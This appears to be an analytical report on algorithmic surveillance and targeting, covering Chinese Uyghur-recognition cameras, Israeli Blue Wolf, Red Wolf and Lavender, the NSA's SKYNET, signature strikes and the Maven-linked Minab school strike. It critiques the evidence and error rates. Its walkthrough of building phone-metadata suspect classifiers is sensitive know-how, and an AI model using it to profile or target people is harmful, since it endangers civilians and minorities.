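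IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) describes a confidential report, dated January 2018, that Huawei had left on its public website. The report lists the functions of Megvii's face recognition software that Huawei had tested on its own equipment, and marks a "Uyghur alert", one of the basic functions, as passed. The result shows that the feature ran on Huawei's system, but gives no error rate.

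IPVM found 12 government projects from 2018 and 2019 whose tenders required Uyghur recognition. All were outside Xinjiang, including in Beijing, Chongqing and Fujian province. Most of the buyers were police departments, but one was a court. The tenders prove that officials asked for software that could recognize Uyghurs, but not that the software they received could do so reliably.

The best evidence of use comes from Sanmenxia, a city in central China. The China Project's *'Automated racism'*, summarising a 2019 New York Times investigation, reports that the authorities there ran a system that checked 500,000 times in a month whether residents were Uyghur. The figure counts checks, not individual people or alarms. There is much less evidence of what police did after an alarm.

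The companies' answers range from denial to silence:

- Huawei told IPVM that the report was "simply a test" with no real-world application. Megvii said it did not design its products to label ethnic groups, but would not discuss the document on the record. China's foreign ministry called the story "purely slander".
- Dahua had denied selling an ethnicity recognition function. The documents offering Uyghur warnings came to light afterwards, as Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police* recounts.
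- Hikvision deleted its camera page when IPVM asked about it, and said it had phased out minority recognition. IPVM objects that the company gave no proof.

There are good reasons to doubt Hikvision's assurance. The company had reportedly begun the phase-out in 2018, yet the camera page went up in April 2019. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China*, a later programmers' guide for one of Hikvision's platforms includes a function, "isEthnic", that returns whether a person belongs to an ethnic minority. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* describes a contract in which the authorities treated the feature as part of the company's "standard configuration".

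### Ethnicity as a field in technical standards

Chinese ministries and local governments publish standards for public surveillance equipment, and tenders refer to them. A 2017 police standard, GA/T 1400.3, lists "ethnicity" and "skin color" among the personal attributes that face recognition systems should detect. Asher-Schapiro reports in *China found using surveillance firms to help write ethnic-tracking specs* that the standards divide faces by dozens of characteristics, down to eyebrow size. The manufacturers Hikvision, Dahua and Uniview, which sold ethnic recognition, helped write the 2017 standard, according to Biometric Update's *China's controversial face biometrics standards co-authored by Dahua, Hikvision, Yitu*.

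The published text does not name any ethnic group. Healy argues that "ethnicity" in practice means "Uyghur". The unpublished 2017 draft used the wording "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur", and several tenders use the categories Han and Uyghur. His inference is sound for those tenders but harder to prove for every camera built to the standard. The standards are officially recommendations, although a supplier of the texts told IPVM that buyers should treat them as mandatory.

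Another standard calls for a score from 0 to 100 for the likelihood that a person belongs to an unspecified ethnic group. Healy attributes it to Xinjiang, but its number, DB4403, has the prefix for Shenzhen, a city on the opposite side of the country. If the prefix is right, the standard is further evidence that ethnic labeling by cameras is a national practice.

### Language models and minority languages

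Language models have extended monitoring to what people write and say. In *The Party's AI* (2025), the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department, reported that Chinese institutions were developing tools to analyse public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. The tools take text, audio or video and assess what people are saying and how they feel about it. The evidence comes largely from official and research documents, which are more informative about the tools' purpose and funding than about their daily use.

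A tool that selects posts written in Uyghur would mostly pick out Uyghurs, even without an ethnic label, because few Han Chinese post in that language. It would miss Uyghurs who write in Chinese.

OpenAI described a more direct attempt in October 2025. It had banned a ChatGPT user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, who had asked for help with a proposal for a system to warn of travel by "high-risk" Uyghurs. The system would have compared transport bookings with police records. This is evidence that an official or a contractor was planning the system, not that it was in operation.

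### Blue Wolf and Red Wolf in the West Bank

Israel's best-known systems in the West Bank recognise individuals. The Washington Post revealed one of them, Blue Wolf, in November 2021, based on accounts from former soldiers, some of whom had spoken to Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimony. A soldier photographs a Palestinian with a phone. The app searches a military database for the face, then shows a colour that indicates whether to detain the person, arrest them or let them go. The database includes family details and a security rating. To fill it, units competed to take the most photographs, with prizes such as a night off.

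Red Wolf is a similar system used at checkpoints in Hebron, a Palestinian city where several hundred Israeli settlers live under army protection. Amnesty International described it in *Automated Apartheid* (2023), based on soldiers' testimony and its own research in the city. A camera scans the face of each person who enters the checkpoint, and the system compares it with a database that holds only Palestinians. If the system finds no entry, soldiers can refuse the person passage and add their face to the database. Settlers do not have to pass through these checkpoints.

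The army told the Post that it carries out routine security operations against terrorism and tries to improve Palestinians' quality of life, but would not discuss its capabilities. The evidence so far rests heavily on testimony, with no leaked code or manual comparable to the Chinese material. The accounts agree on the main point, that the software returns an identity and an instruction.

Nobody has shown that either system estimates from a face whether a person is Palestinian. The sorting happens earlier, when the authorities decide whom to register, whose face to store and who must use the checkpoint. This sorting follows legal status more closely than ethnicity. A Palestinian citizen of Israel and a Palestinian resident of Hebron have different legal statuses, although no face classifier could distinguish them.

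A Uyghur alarm can flag someone on whom the police hold no record, whereas Red Wolf depends on prior registration, which is why soldiers needed so many photographs. A false match in Red Wolf gives someone another person's security rating. Better face recognition would reduce such mistakes but would not change who has to be scanned.

A ban on software that infers ethnicity from faces would cover the Uyghur alarms but not Red Wolf. A rule that covered Red Wolf would have to address who is in the database and what a match allows soldiers to do. Israel can argue that it distinguishes people by status and security risk, not by ethnicity. Whether that argument succeeds depends on discrimination law. The army's use of face recognition inside Gaza raises further questions because it is connected with attacks.

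### Russia, India and the United States

There is less evidence from other countries. In 2025, Russian media reported that St Petersburg officials said the city had added ethnicity recognition to some of its cameras. If the officials' statements are accurate, this is the closest known parallel to the Chinese cameras. There is no public test of the software or record of how police use its output.

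In India, the chief minister of Maharashtra announced in early 2026 that the state was developing a tool with the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay to screen suspected Bangladeshi migrants by their speech. Nearly 100 million Indians speak Bengali, and dialects are shared across the border, so even a perfect dialect classifier could not establish a speaker's citizenship.

US immigration agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which the news site 404 Media revealed in 2025, to compare a person's face with government photographs and retrieve an identity. The app is not known to classify people by ethnicity, but it can still affect some groups more than others, because agents choose whom to scan and false matches are more common for some groups.

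### How strong the evidence of a demographic label is

The list below ranks systems by the strength of the evidence that software produced a demographic label, strongest first, not by harm. The Xinjiang platform ranks low, although the evidence linking it to mass detention is stronger than for any other system here.

| System | Was a demographic label an output? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese camera software | Yes: "Uyghur", "Han" or "minority" | Product manuals, a passed test, tenders and reported use in Sanmenxia |
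| Chinese camera standards | Yes, as a specified attribute | Published standards, which do not prove use |
| St Petersburg cameras | Reportedly, ethnicity | Officials' statements |
| Maharashtra speech tool | Planned: suspected origin | A government announcement |
| Chinese minority-language monitoring | Not shown; the language does the sorting | Official and research documents |
| Xinjiang platform | Not shown; it produced alerts, and ethnicity was an input to related risk scores | App code, leaked files and testimony |
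| Blue Wolf and Red Wolf | Not shown; they returned an identity and an instruction | Soldiers' testimony and Amnesty's research |
| Mobile Fortify | Not shown; it returns an identity | Press reports |

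## Scoring people by their pattern of life, and what small error rates do

The soldier at the checkpoint held the driver because software rated his resemblance to known fighters at 64 out of 100. Pattern-of-life analysis can produce such a score from phone records alone, without a face, name or ethnic label. It infers who people are or what they do from their movements, contacts and habits over time. Whether it flags more innocent people than real suspects depends as much on how rare the suspects are as on its error rate.

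### From phone records to a score

A phone company's call records show which phones connected, when, for how long and through which masts, but not what anyone said. From a month of these records, an analyst can calculate a set of numbers, called features, for each phone. These might include how many masts the phone used, its calls per day, the number of other phones it contacted, the number of nights it was away from its usual place, and how often its owner switched it off or changed the SIM card.

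To train a model, analysts then label the phones of known suspects "yes" and a random sample of other phones "no", assuming that hardly any of the random ones belong to suspects. A simple model averages the suspects' features and measures how far every other phone is from that average. A more powerful method, the random forest, builds many decision trees. Each tree is fitted to a random part of the data and consists of a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the phone used more than 30 masts. A phone's score is the share of trees that end in "yes". The software scores every phone it has records for and ranks them by score, and analysts look at the top of the list or at everything above a threshold.

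A high score means a person's phone use resembles that of known suspects, which is weak evidence of what that person does. A lorry driver, a trader with shops in two cities and a reporter who interviews militants may travel and make calls in patterns similar to a militant's.

### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

The best-documented system of this kind is SKYNET, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) used to look for al-Qaeda's couriers in Pakistan. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces NSA slides from June 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked. Al-Qaeda's leaders were wary of phones and sent messages by hand, so a courier could lead the agency to them. The NSA had the phone identifiers of seven couriers. Its analysts wanted to know whether software could find other people who "behave similarly" among the users of about 55 million phones in Pakistan, without tracing calls to or from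 the known couriers.

The model used 80 features. A companion presentation that The Intercept published lists patterns that interested the analysts: regular trips between Peshawar and Lahore, visits to particular towns, phones that only received calls or were often switched off, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, overnight trips, and visits to airports. Analysts also asked whom a traveller called on arrival and who else was in the area at the time. The courier model was one of several components, and one slide calls for a "human in the loop" to evaluate and prioritise the results.

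The features visible in the slides do not include ethnicity, sex or age, but some could act as proxies. Peshawar is the largest city in Pakistan's mostly Pashtun north-west, so a model that gives weight to trips there would probably score Pashtuns higher on average than other Pakistanis. The slides have no breakdown by group, so this effect cannot be measured from them.

With only seven couriers, the analysts could not keep a separate set for testing. Instead, they left out each courier in turn, trained the model on the rest, and checked how highly it scored the one left out. They then took a threshold at which the model missed half of the couriers and counted every random Pakistani phone that scored above it as a false alarm. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, has published a more legible copy of the results.

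| Method | Examples used in training | False alarm rate when half the couriers are missed | Phones already under surveillance in the top 100 of 55 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 50% | 0.13 (expected) |
| Distance from the average courier | Known couriers | 20% | Not given |
| Random forest | Known couriers | 0.18% | 1 |
| Random forest | Known couriers and numbers from intelligence reports | 0.008% | 6 |

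The improvement from 20% to 0.008% rests on very little data. The test used 100,000 random phones, so a rate of 0.008% means about eight false alarms. The threshold depended on the scores of seven couriers, so one unusual score could have moved it a long way. All seven worked for al-Qaeda's senior leadership. If they were more like one another than like the couriers the NSA had yet to find, the model would miss more than half of those couriers.

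Analysts chose the extra training examples by collecting phone numbers from reports containing the word "courier" and keeping those with "interesting" travel patterns, so the model partly learned what analysts already found interesting. Adding these examples also made the results slightly worse on another measure, how near the top of the list the removed couriers ranked.

The statistician Patrick Ball criticized the testing in 2016, saying that there were far too few known cases and that testing a model on the records that trained it gives a wildly optimistic result. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) also stresses that the NSA tested the system by having it find one of the same seven people. The objection about reusing training records is only partly fair, because the analysts removed each courier from the training data before testing the model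 on him. But it is unclear whether they did the same with the 100,000 random phones, and they reported no test on couriers discovered later.

Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, had the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. The NSA's slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and of the Muslim Brotherhood. Zaidan, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden, denied belonging to either. The model worked if the aim was to find people in contact with al-Qaeda's leaders, but the score was worthless as evidence that he was a member, because a journalist covering al-Qaeda would travel the way a member does.

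Sources disagree about whether such scores led to anyone's death. Anwar and Klonowska (2025), in *The Techno-Legal Co-production of Terrorist Suspects*, treat SKYNET's output as a kill list and write that some people on it faced drone attacks. The slides do not show this. They present the findings as preliminary, and the agency would have lost a lead by killing a courier. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* says metadata analysis was much more likely to be one of several sources that informed human decisions. Zaidan sued the US government, but a federal judge dismissed his claims in 2018, finding that only speculation connected SKYNET with a kill list. Anwar and Klonowska found little credible information about the programme after 2016, so nobody outside the government can say whether the NSA improved the model, dropped it or came to rely on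 it.

### Why a small error rate can flag more civilians than fighters

If the NSA had applied the final model's threshold to all 55 million phones, a false alarm rate of 0.008% would have produced about 4,400 false alarms. Nextgov calculated that the earlier rate of 0.18% would have produced about 99,000. If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers (a hypothetical number) and the model found half of them, about 10% of the flagged phones would belong to couriers at the lower false alarm rate, and about 0.5% at the higher one.

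These percentages are positive predictive values. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who really belong to the sought category:

PPV = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here s is the share of fighters the system flags, p is the share of the population who are fighters, and f, the false positive rate, is the share of civilians the system flags.

Suppose 10,000 of 1,000,000 adults (1%) are fighters. A system flags 90% of the fighters and has a false positive rate of 1%, so it flags 9,000 fighters and 9,900 of the 990,000 civilians. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who are fighters, is 9,000 / 18,900, or about 48%. More than half of the people it flags are civilians, even though it classifies 99% of civilians correctly. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% reduces wrongly flagged civilians to 990 and raises the PPV to about 90%.

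| Fighters in the population | False positive rate | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |

The bottom two rows could describe the same software used in a quieter province, where there are fewer fighters to find but almost as many civilians it could mistake for them.

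The formula is correct when its three inputs are correct for the people the system scores, but in a war they seldom are. The number of fighters is usually an estimate. The other two inputs come from tests on people whose status was presumed, and they can change if fighters learn about the system and leave their phones at home. The calculation also assumes that each person is scored once. If the software scores the population again every week and flags anyone who has ever crossed the threshold, false positives accumulate. "Fighter" also has to mean the same thing in the test as in the field, because a system that is good at finding people who associate with fighters may be poor at finding the fighters themselves.

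A human check improves the PPV if it brings in evidence the model didn't use. For example, an analyst who listens to a suspect's calls may discover that he sells carpets, but one who only rechecks the travel records that produced the score is likely to repeat the model's mistake.

As with face recognition, false positive rates can differ between groups, and the PPV then differs too. Suppose 10% of the adults in the first row belong to group B, 1% of each group are fighters, and the system flags 90% of the fighters in both. People in group B often travel through a border area where fighters also move, so the system wrongly flags 5.5% of their civilians, compared with 0.5% of everyone else's. The overall false positive rate is still 1%, and the system flags 9,900 civilians as before, but 5,445 of them are from group B. The PPV is about 14% for members of group B and 65% for other people. A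 commander who knew only the overall figure of 48% would trust the flags on group B far too much.

### Signature strikes and military-age males

A signature strike is an attack on people chosen for their observed behaviour or traits, without knowing their names. The United States carried out many with drones in Pakistan from about 2008, and later in Yemen. The behaviour might be a convoy of armed men driving towards the Afghan border, or what looked like exercises at a training camp. Some American officials doubted how well the CIA could interpret such scenes. A New York Times investigation from May 2012 reported a joke within the government that the agency would mistake three men doing jumping jacks for a terrorist training camp.

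Several writers describe these strikes as the work of algorithms. *Deadly Algorithms*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, describes analysts using data analytics to define "terrorist" behaviour and match it to people on the ground. *Killer algorithms*, an opinion article in the Jordan Times, argues that a strike that killed civilians in Yemen almost certainly followed a software recommendation. This is an inference, because the public record shows that analysts used phone data and drone video, but not how far software chose the targets.

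The clearest demographic rule from this period classified people by sex, apparent age and location, and needed no machine learning. The same New York Times investigation, citing administration officials, reported that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. SIPRI's paper on bias similarly notes that researchers were studying the assumption that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets well before the current debate about military AI.

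Such a rule would perform very poorly on the general population. If half of the million adults in the example are men and all 10,000 fighters are among them, it identifies every fighter but has a PPV of 2%. Officials defended the reported practice by saying that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or in the company of a senior al-Qaeda member, were probably up to no good. This is a valid argument about the base rate. If eight of the ten men in a compound are fighters, counting all ten as fighters is right 80% of the time. But the argument depends on knowing the share of fighters, which the government never published.

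The rule concerned how officials counted the dead, not how they chose whom to attack. It could still affect later attacks, because it removed the evidence of error. If officials record every man killed in a strike as a combatant, the recorded PPV for men is 100%, however many of them were civilians. A model trained on those records would learn the same assumption.

The US government denied that it treated all military-age males near a target as combatants. It said in a policy statement in May 2013, and again in July 2016 when the director of national intelligence published casualty figures, that such males may be non-combatants. The 2016 figures put non-combatant deaths at between 64 and 116 in 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities from 2009 to 2015. Outside organisations' estimates ranged from about 200 to 900. The government said it had intelligence that those organisations lacked.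 Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, defended signature strikes in 2016, writing that the intelligence behind them had come from many sources over a long time.

Obama's 2013 policy guidance required near certainty that a strike would not kill non-combatants. Anwar and Klonowska note that it allowed agencies to kill someone whose full name they did not know if they had used "all reasonably available resources" to identify him.

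The denial and the 2012 report are partly compatible, because officials could reject an automatic rule and still accept very weak evidence that a particular man was a combatant. Just Security refers to records in which US officials classified the vast majority of people killed in drone strikes as "unknown", which is hard to reconcile with a count in which nearly everybody is a confirmed combatant.

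A strike in Afghanistan shows how people apply such categories by eye. In February 2010, a drone crew in Nevada followed three vehicles in Uruzgan province. Intelligence analysts watching the video reported possible children, the crew objected, and the children became "adolescents" in later reports. The crew also passed on a count of "military-age males". Helicopters then attacked the convoy, which was carrying civilians. The US military counted 15 or 16 dead, and village elders counted 23, including two small boys. The Los Angeles Times published much of the crew's conversation in 2011. Humans made all the age and sex estimates from blurred video, and those estimates directly affected whether the people in the vehicles looked like a threat.

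### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, is a decision-support system that combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports to help staff plan attacks. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that staff can plan a strike in one program by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that US officials said they relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. According to The Decoder, Maven used Anthropic's language model Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

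That morning a US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission put the dead at 157, while Iranian state media reported 182, including 168 children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite images analysed by Amnesty International. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school had its own website by 2026.

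Nearly all the explanations that have reached the press involve an old record that nobody corrected:

- A preliminary US inquiry found that outdated data still listed the building as military, according to The New York Times (2026). Investigators also examined whether AI models or other software were to blame.
- Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. Human reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite photographs.
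- An analyst had noticed changes at the site and flagged them in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets, partly because their computer systems were not connected. The Decoder takes this from a Los Angeles Times report.
- Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were built into the Pentagon's own target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

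These accounts do not rule out that Maven contributed to the error. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. If so, the software passed on a false record, and the speed of planning may have left people less time to catch it. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. General David Petraeus, a former CIA director, said he believed a human had made the final decision, which could be true even if Maven recommended the site.

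The school was already in the records under the wrong description, and there is no public evidence that Maven also mistook a picture of it for something else. Image recognition is another possible source of error, though. Livingstone quotes figures from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, but the system has changed since then.

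The UN mission concluded that the school building itself was the target, and rejected the explanation that a missile aimed at the base had gone astray. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) says the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. These findings do not mean the attackers knew the building was a school. Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth said in March that the United States never targets civilians (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

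No public evidence suggests that demographic classification played a part in the attack. The error was about a building's use, and none of the reports mentions software that scored the people inside by ethnicity, sex, age or allegiance. Maven's reported role therefore differs from that of Lavender, the Israeli system that reportedly rated individuals in Gaza. Pattern-of-life analysis might have prevented the strike, since a few mornings of observation would have shown children arriving for lessons. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, so it remains unknown what Maven showed its users and what they checked.

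## Lavender and related systems in Gaza

Israeli military intelligence reportedly used software called Lavender to rate individuals in Gaza. The main public account of it is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects much of what they said, and no independent expert is known to have examined the software.

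### From phone data to an air strike

In earlier wars, according to the officers, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. Staff first had to establish a man's rank, his address and when he was at home, which was feasible for a few dozen names. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever his rank. Israel had not routinely tracked the tens of thousands of junior members.

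Political leaders were also demanding more targets. The opinion essay *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet discussion about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported that the army had struck 1,500 targets, the prime minister asked why not 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. By day 35, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. That total includes buildings, so it does not show how many of the targets came from Lavender.

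The officers said Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost all of them a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant in Hamas or in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Its full list of features is not public, but Yossi Sariel, then head of Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, had described a similar "target machine" in a 2021 book. His examples of suspicious features included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. The last two would be poor evidence in a war that drove most of Gaza's people from their homes, because civilians were changing phones and addresses too.

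Human Rights Watch believes Lavender used positive-unlabelled learning, which looks for people who resemble known militants among a population of unknown status, much as the NSA's courier model did in Pakistan. The evidence for this doesn't depend on anonymous sources, because the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool that rated people by their similarity to known militants in a 2023 lecture, and said the army had used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch thinks this tool was either Lavender or built on the same technology.

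**Threshold.** The lecturer also said that staff ranked the results and chose the threshold for attack. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets. At times this added police officers and civil defence workers to the targets, though in his view they did not really endanger soldiers.

About two weeks into the war, the army reportedly let officers act on Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name. For junior suspects, the remaining check was whether the target was a man. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and could tell the person's sex from the voice. The reasoning was that the armed groups' military wings had no women, so a woman's voice meant a mistake. This check could detect that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother,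 or that Lavender had rated a male civilian too highly.

A tool called "Where's Daddy?" then alerted the army when the man entered his family home, usually at night. The officers said the army chose homes first because people were easier to find there than during military activity. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but did not confirm further technical details. It also warned that a phone is a poor proxy for its owner and that estimating its position from mobile masts is too imprecise for a strike on a particular house. The officers said that bombs had hit houses on several occasions when the target was not there, because nobody had verified his presence in real time.

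Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative it targeted. It had previously allowed none for men of that rank. It authorised more than 100 for some battalion and brigade commanders.

Software often estimated the number of civilians in a house. According to +972 Magazine, the program started with the number of people who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who were thought to have left. If half were thought to have left, a house of ten people would count as five. Because families tend to leave or stay together, such a figure can be wrong for nearly every house even if it is right on average. It is also likely to be too low for the houses the army bombed, because the army waited until the father had come home, and a house he returns to at night is more likely than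 most to have his family in it.

Some evidence supports this part of the account. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the military had apparently published by mistake in the source code of its evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and gave population figures for each, consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military used the data for.

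The officers said the army preferred unguided bombs for junior targets, which are cheaper and can bring down a whole building on its occupants. The IDF replied that unguided bombs are standard weapons, that aircraft systems calculate where to release them, and that the clear majority of the munitions it used were precision-guided. Both accounts could be true, since the army could have preferred unguided bombs for junior targets while using mostly precision-guided munitions overall.

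### What the figures of 37,000 and 10% measure

Four of the officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. B. said this was a peak and that the number kept changing with the threshold. It is a count of people marked, not of people attacked or killed, and nobody has published how many of them the army later bombed. The IDF denies that a list of people to kill existed.

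The 10% error rate comes from a check made before the decision to rely on Lavender's lists. Intelligence staff manually investigated a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it had correctly identified an affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases.

The 10% error rate is therefore the share of flagged people who were wrongly marked, which makes the positive predictive value 90%. Applied to 37,000 people, it implies that about 3,700 were wrongly marked, which is less than 0.2% of Gaza's residents, not one civilian in ten.

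The figure of 3,700 is rough. If the sample was 300 people (the exact number is unknown), sampling error alone means the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The threshold matters more, because lowering it adds people who resemble known militants less closely, which should raise the error rate. If staff took the sample at a strict threshold and the list reached 37,000 at a looser one, multiplying the sample's error rate by 37,000 understates the errors. The check for a male voice would have reduced the errors by removing some people, unless the sample already allowed for it.

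It is also unclear what counted as an error, because the magazine gives two different tests. The first is affiliation with Hamas, but it later writes that the other 10% were not members of Hamas's military wing. A person could meet the first test but not the second, because Hamas also governed Gaza, and its government employed police officers, rescue workers and clerks. Someone who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A model trained on this data would tend to select similar people, and a reviewer who checked only whether a man was linked to Hamas would mark those selections as correct.

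"Linked to Hamas" is a looser test than "lawful target", which depends on the law of distinction. Suppose that one in ten of the 33,300 people whom Lavender marked "correctly" had only a civilian job in the Hamas government. Adding these 3,330 people to the 3,700 marked incorrectly would raise the share of people on the list who were not fighters from 10% to 19%. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and no public data exist from which to calculate the real one.

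The officers said Lavender's typical mistakes included flagging militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a militant's former phone. They said it could also flag police and civil defence workers because they communicated in similar patterns to fighters. More computing power would not fix most of these errors. Distinguishing two men with the same name requires better records, and a rescue worker whose job involves talking to militants really does have the contacts that the model treats as suspicious.

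Some officers defended the approach. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another argued that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time, and that the army had to accept some mistaken attacks. Both arguments are about whether the error rate was acceptable, not what it was. The second officer also assumed that the person was a junior militant, which the check was supposed to establish.

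### The Gospel

A separate system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings and other structures as targets. The figures of 37,000 and 10% do not apply to it. According to Human Rights Watch, media reports describe four categories of target: military sites, tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Power targets are civilian structures, such as high-rises, that the army reportedly attacked to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. A former intelligence officer quoted by The Conversation called the system "a mass assassination factory".

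Less is known about how the Gospel works, although the military has written about it more openly and named it in a 2023 article on its website. It would typically err by misjudging what a building is used for, as in Minab. The two systems can still lead to the same address, because a suspected militant's home is one of the Gospel's categories and also where the army would look for a man Lavender had marked.

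### Facial recognition at Gaza's checkpoints

Israel has also used facial recognition on Palestinians in Gaza, though reports link it more to detention than to air strikes. The New York Times revealed the programme in March 2024, citing Israeli intelligence officers, military officials and soldiers. Unit 8200 first used it to look for Israeli hostages. After ground troops entered Gaza, the army placed cameras at checkpoints on roads Palestinians were using to flee south, and scanned their faces without their knowledge or consent.

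The software came from Corsight, an Israeli company, and officers supplemented it with Google Photos. They uploaded pictures of known people and used the service's ordinary search function to find the same faces in other images. Corsight's software reportedly struggled with grainy footage and partly hidden faces, and one officer said the technology had sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants.

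The best-known case is that of Mosab Abu Toha, a Palestinian poet whom soldiers pulled out of a crowd at a checkpoint in November 2023. He said they blindfolded, beat and interrogated him. They returned him to Gaza two days later without explanation. Israeli officials told the newspaper that cameras had identified him and a program had then found him on a wanted list. By that account, the software recognised him correctly and the mistake was in the list, so more accurate face recognition would have made his detention more certain.

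The military told the newspaper that it carries out necessary security and intelligence operations while trying to minimise harm to uninvolved people, but would not discuss its capabilities. Sariel's book mentions photographs among the data a target machine could use, so a link between face matches and Lavender's scores is possible, but no public evidence shows that there was one.

### What the film *NAZA* adds

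Abraham and Rachel Szor later directed *NAZA*, a documentary on the same subject. It opened at the Venice Film Festival in September 2026 and has been free online since 7 December. The title is a Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. Officers used it to count expected civilian deaths, calling a strike expected to kill 15 civilians "15 Naza". Abraham and Szor (2026) say they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. They had already published some of the testimony in earlier articles, so the film does not add 24 new witnesses to the six from 2024. Abraham was also the journalist behind the 2024 testimony.

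The film's most important addition concerns what officers knew before a strike. The 2024 account largely described inattention: brief checks, statistical estimates and bombs dropped on houses nobody was watching. In the film, one officer describes hundreds of cases in which he was aware of a family's ordinary life, such as a television programme, a prayer or a crying baby, and then cleared the bombing. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) reports that the army gathered data from thousands of hacked phones, and that the words "daddy's home" on a child's phone were enough to trigger an air strike. Those words are better evidence that a man is at home than the position of his own phone, but they are also evidence that a child is there.

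The film includes more testimony about limits on civilian deaths. An interviewee quoted in a review by The National (2026) says, "Twenty Naza became a benchmark." Abraham told Balmer that the number could sometimes reach 500.

Abraham and Szor conclude that the killing of civilians was deliberate and that the supposed targets were almost incidental. This goes further than the testimony about Lavender, because an officer who knowingly accepts a family's deaths to kill one man has not necessarily set out to kill the family. However, the film also quotes an officer who said the objective was "to destroy". The law of genocide governs what such evidence can prove about the state's intentions.

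### The military's reply

The IDF responded to the newspaper reports in 2024 and to the film in September and October 2026, and its position has been fairly consistent. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) lists the seven points of its most detailed reply, several of which directly contradict the interviewees.

| Question | Anonymous intelligence sources | IDF |
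|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | Software that rates people and marks targets | A database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, not a list of approved targets |
| Who identifies a target? | In practice the software, followed by a check of about 20 seconds for junior men | An authorised intelligence officer; a commander then decides whether to strike |
| How many civilians may a strike endanger? | 15 or 20 for a junior operative, and over 100 for some commanders | There is no automatic allowance, and each strike needs its own assessment |
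| What was the highest expected toll? | Up to 500 | Never 500 or anything close |

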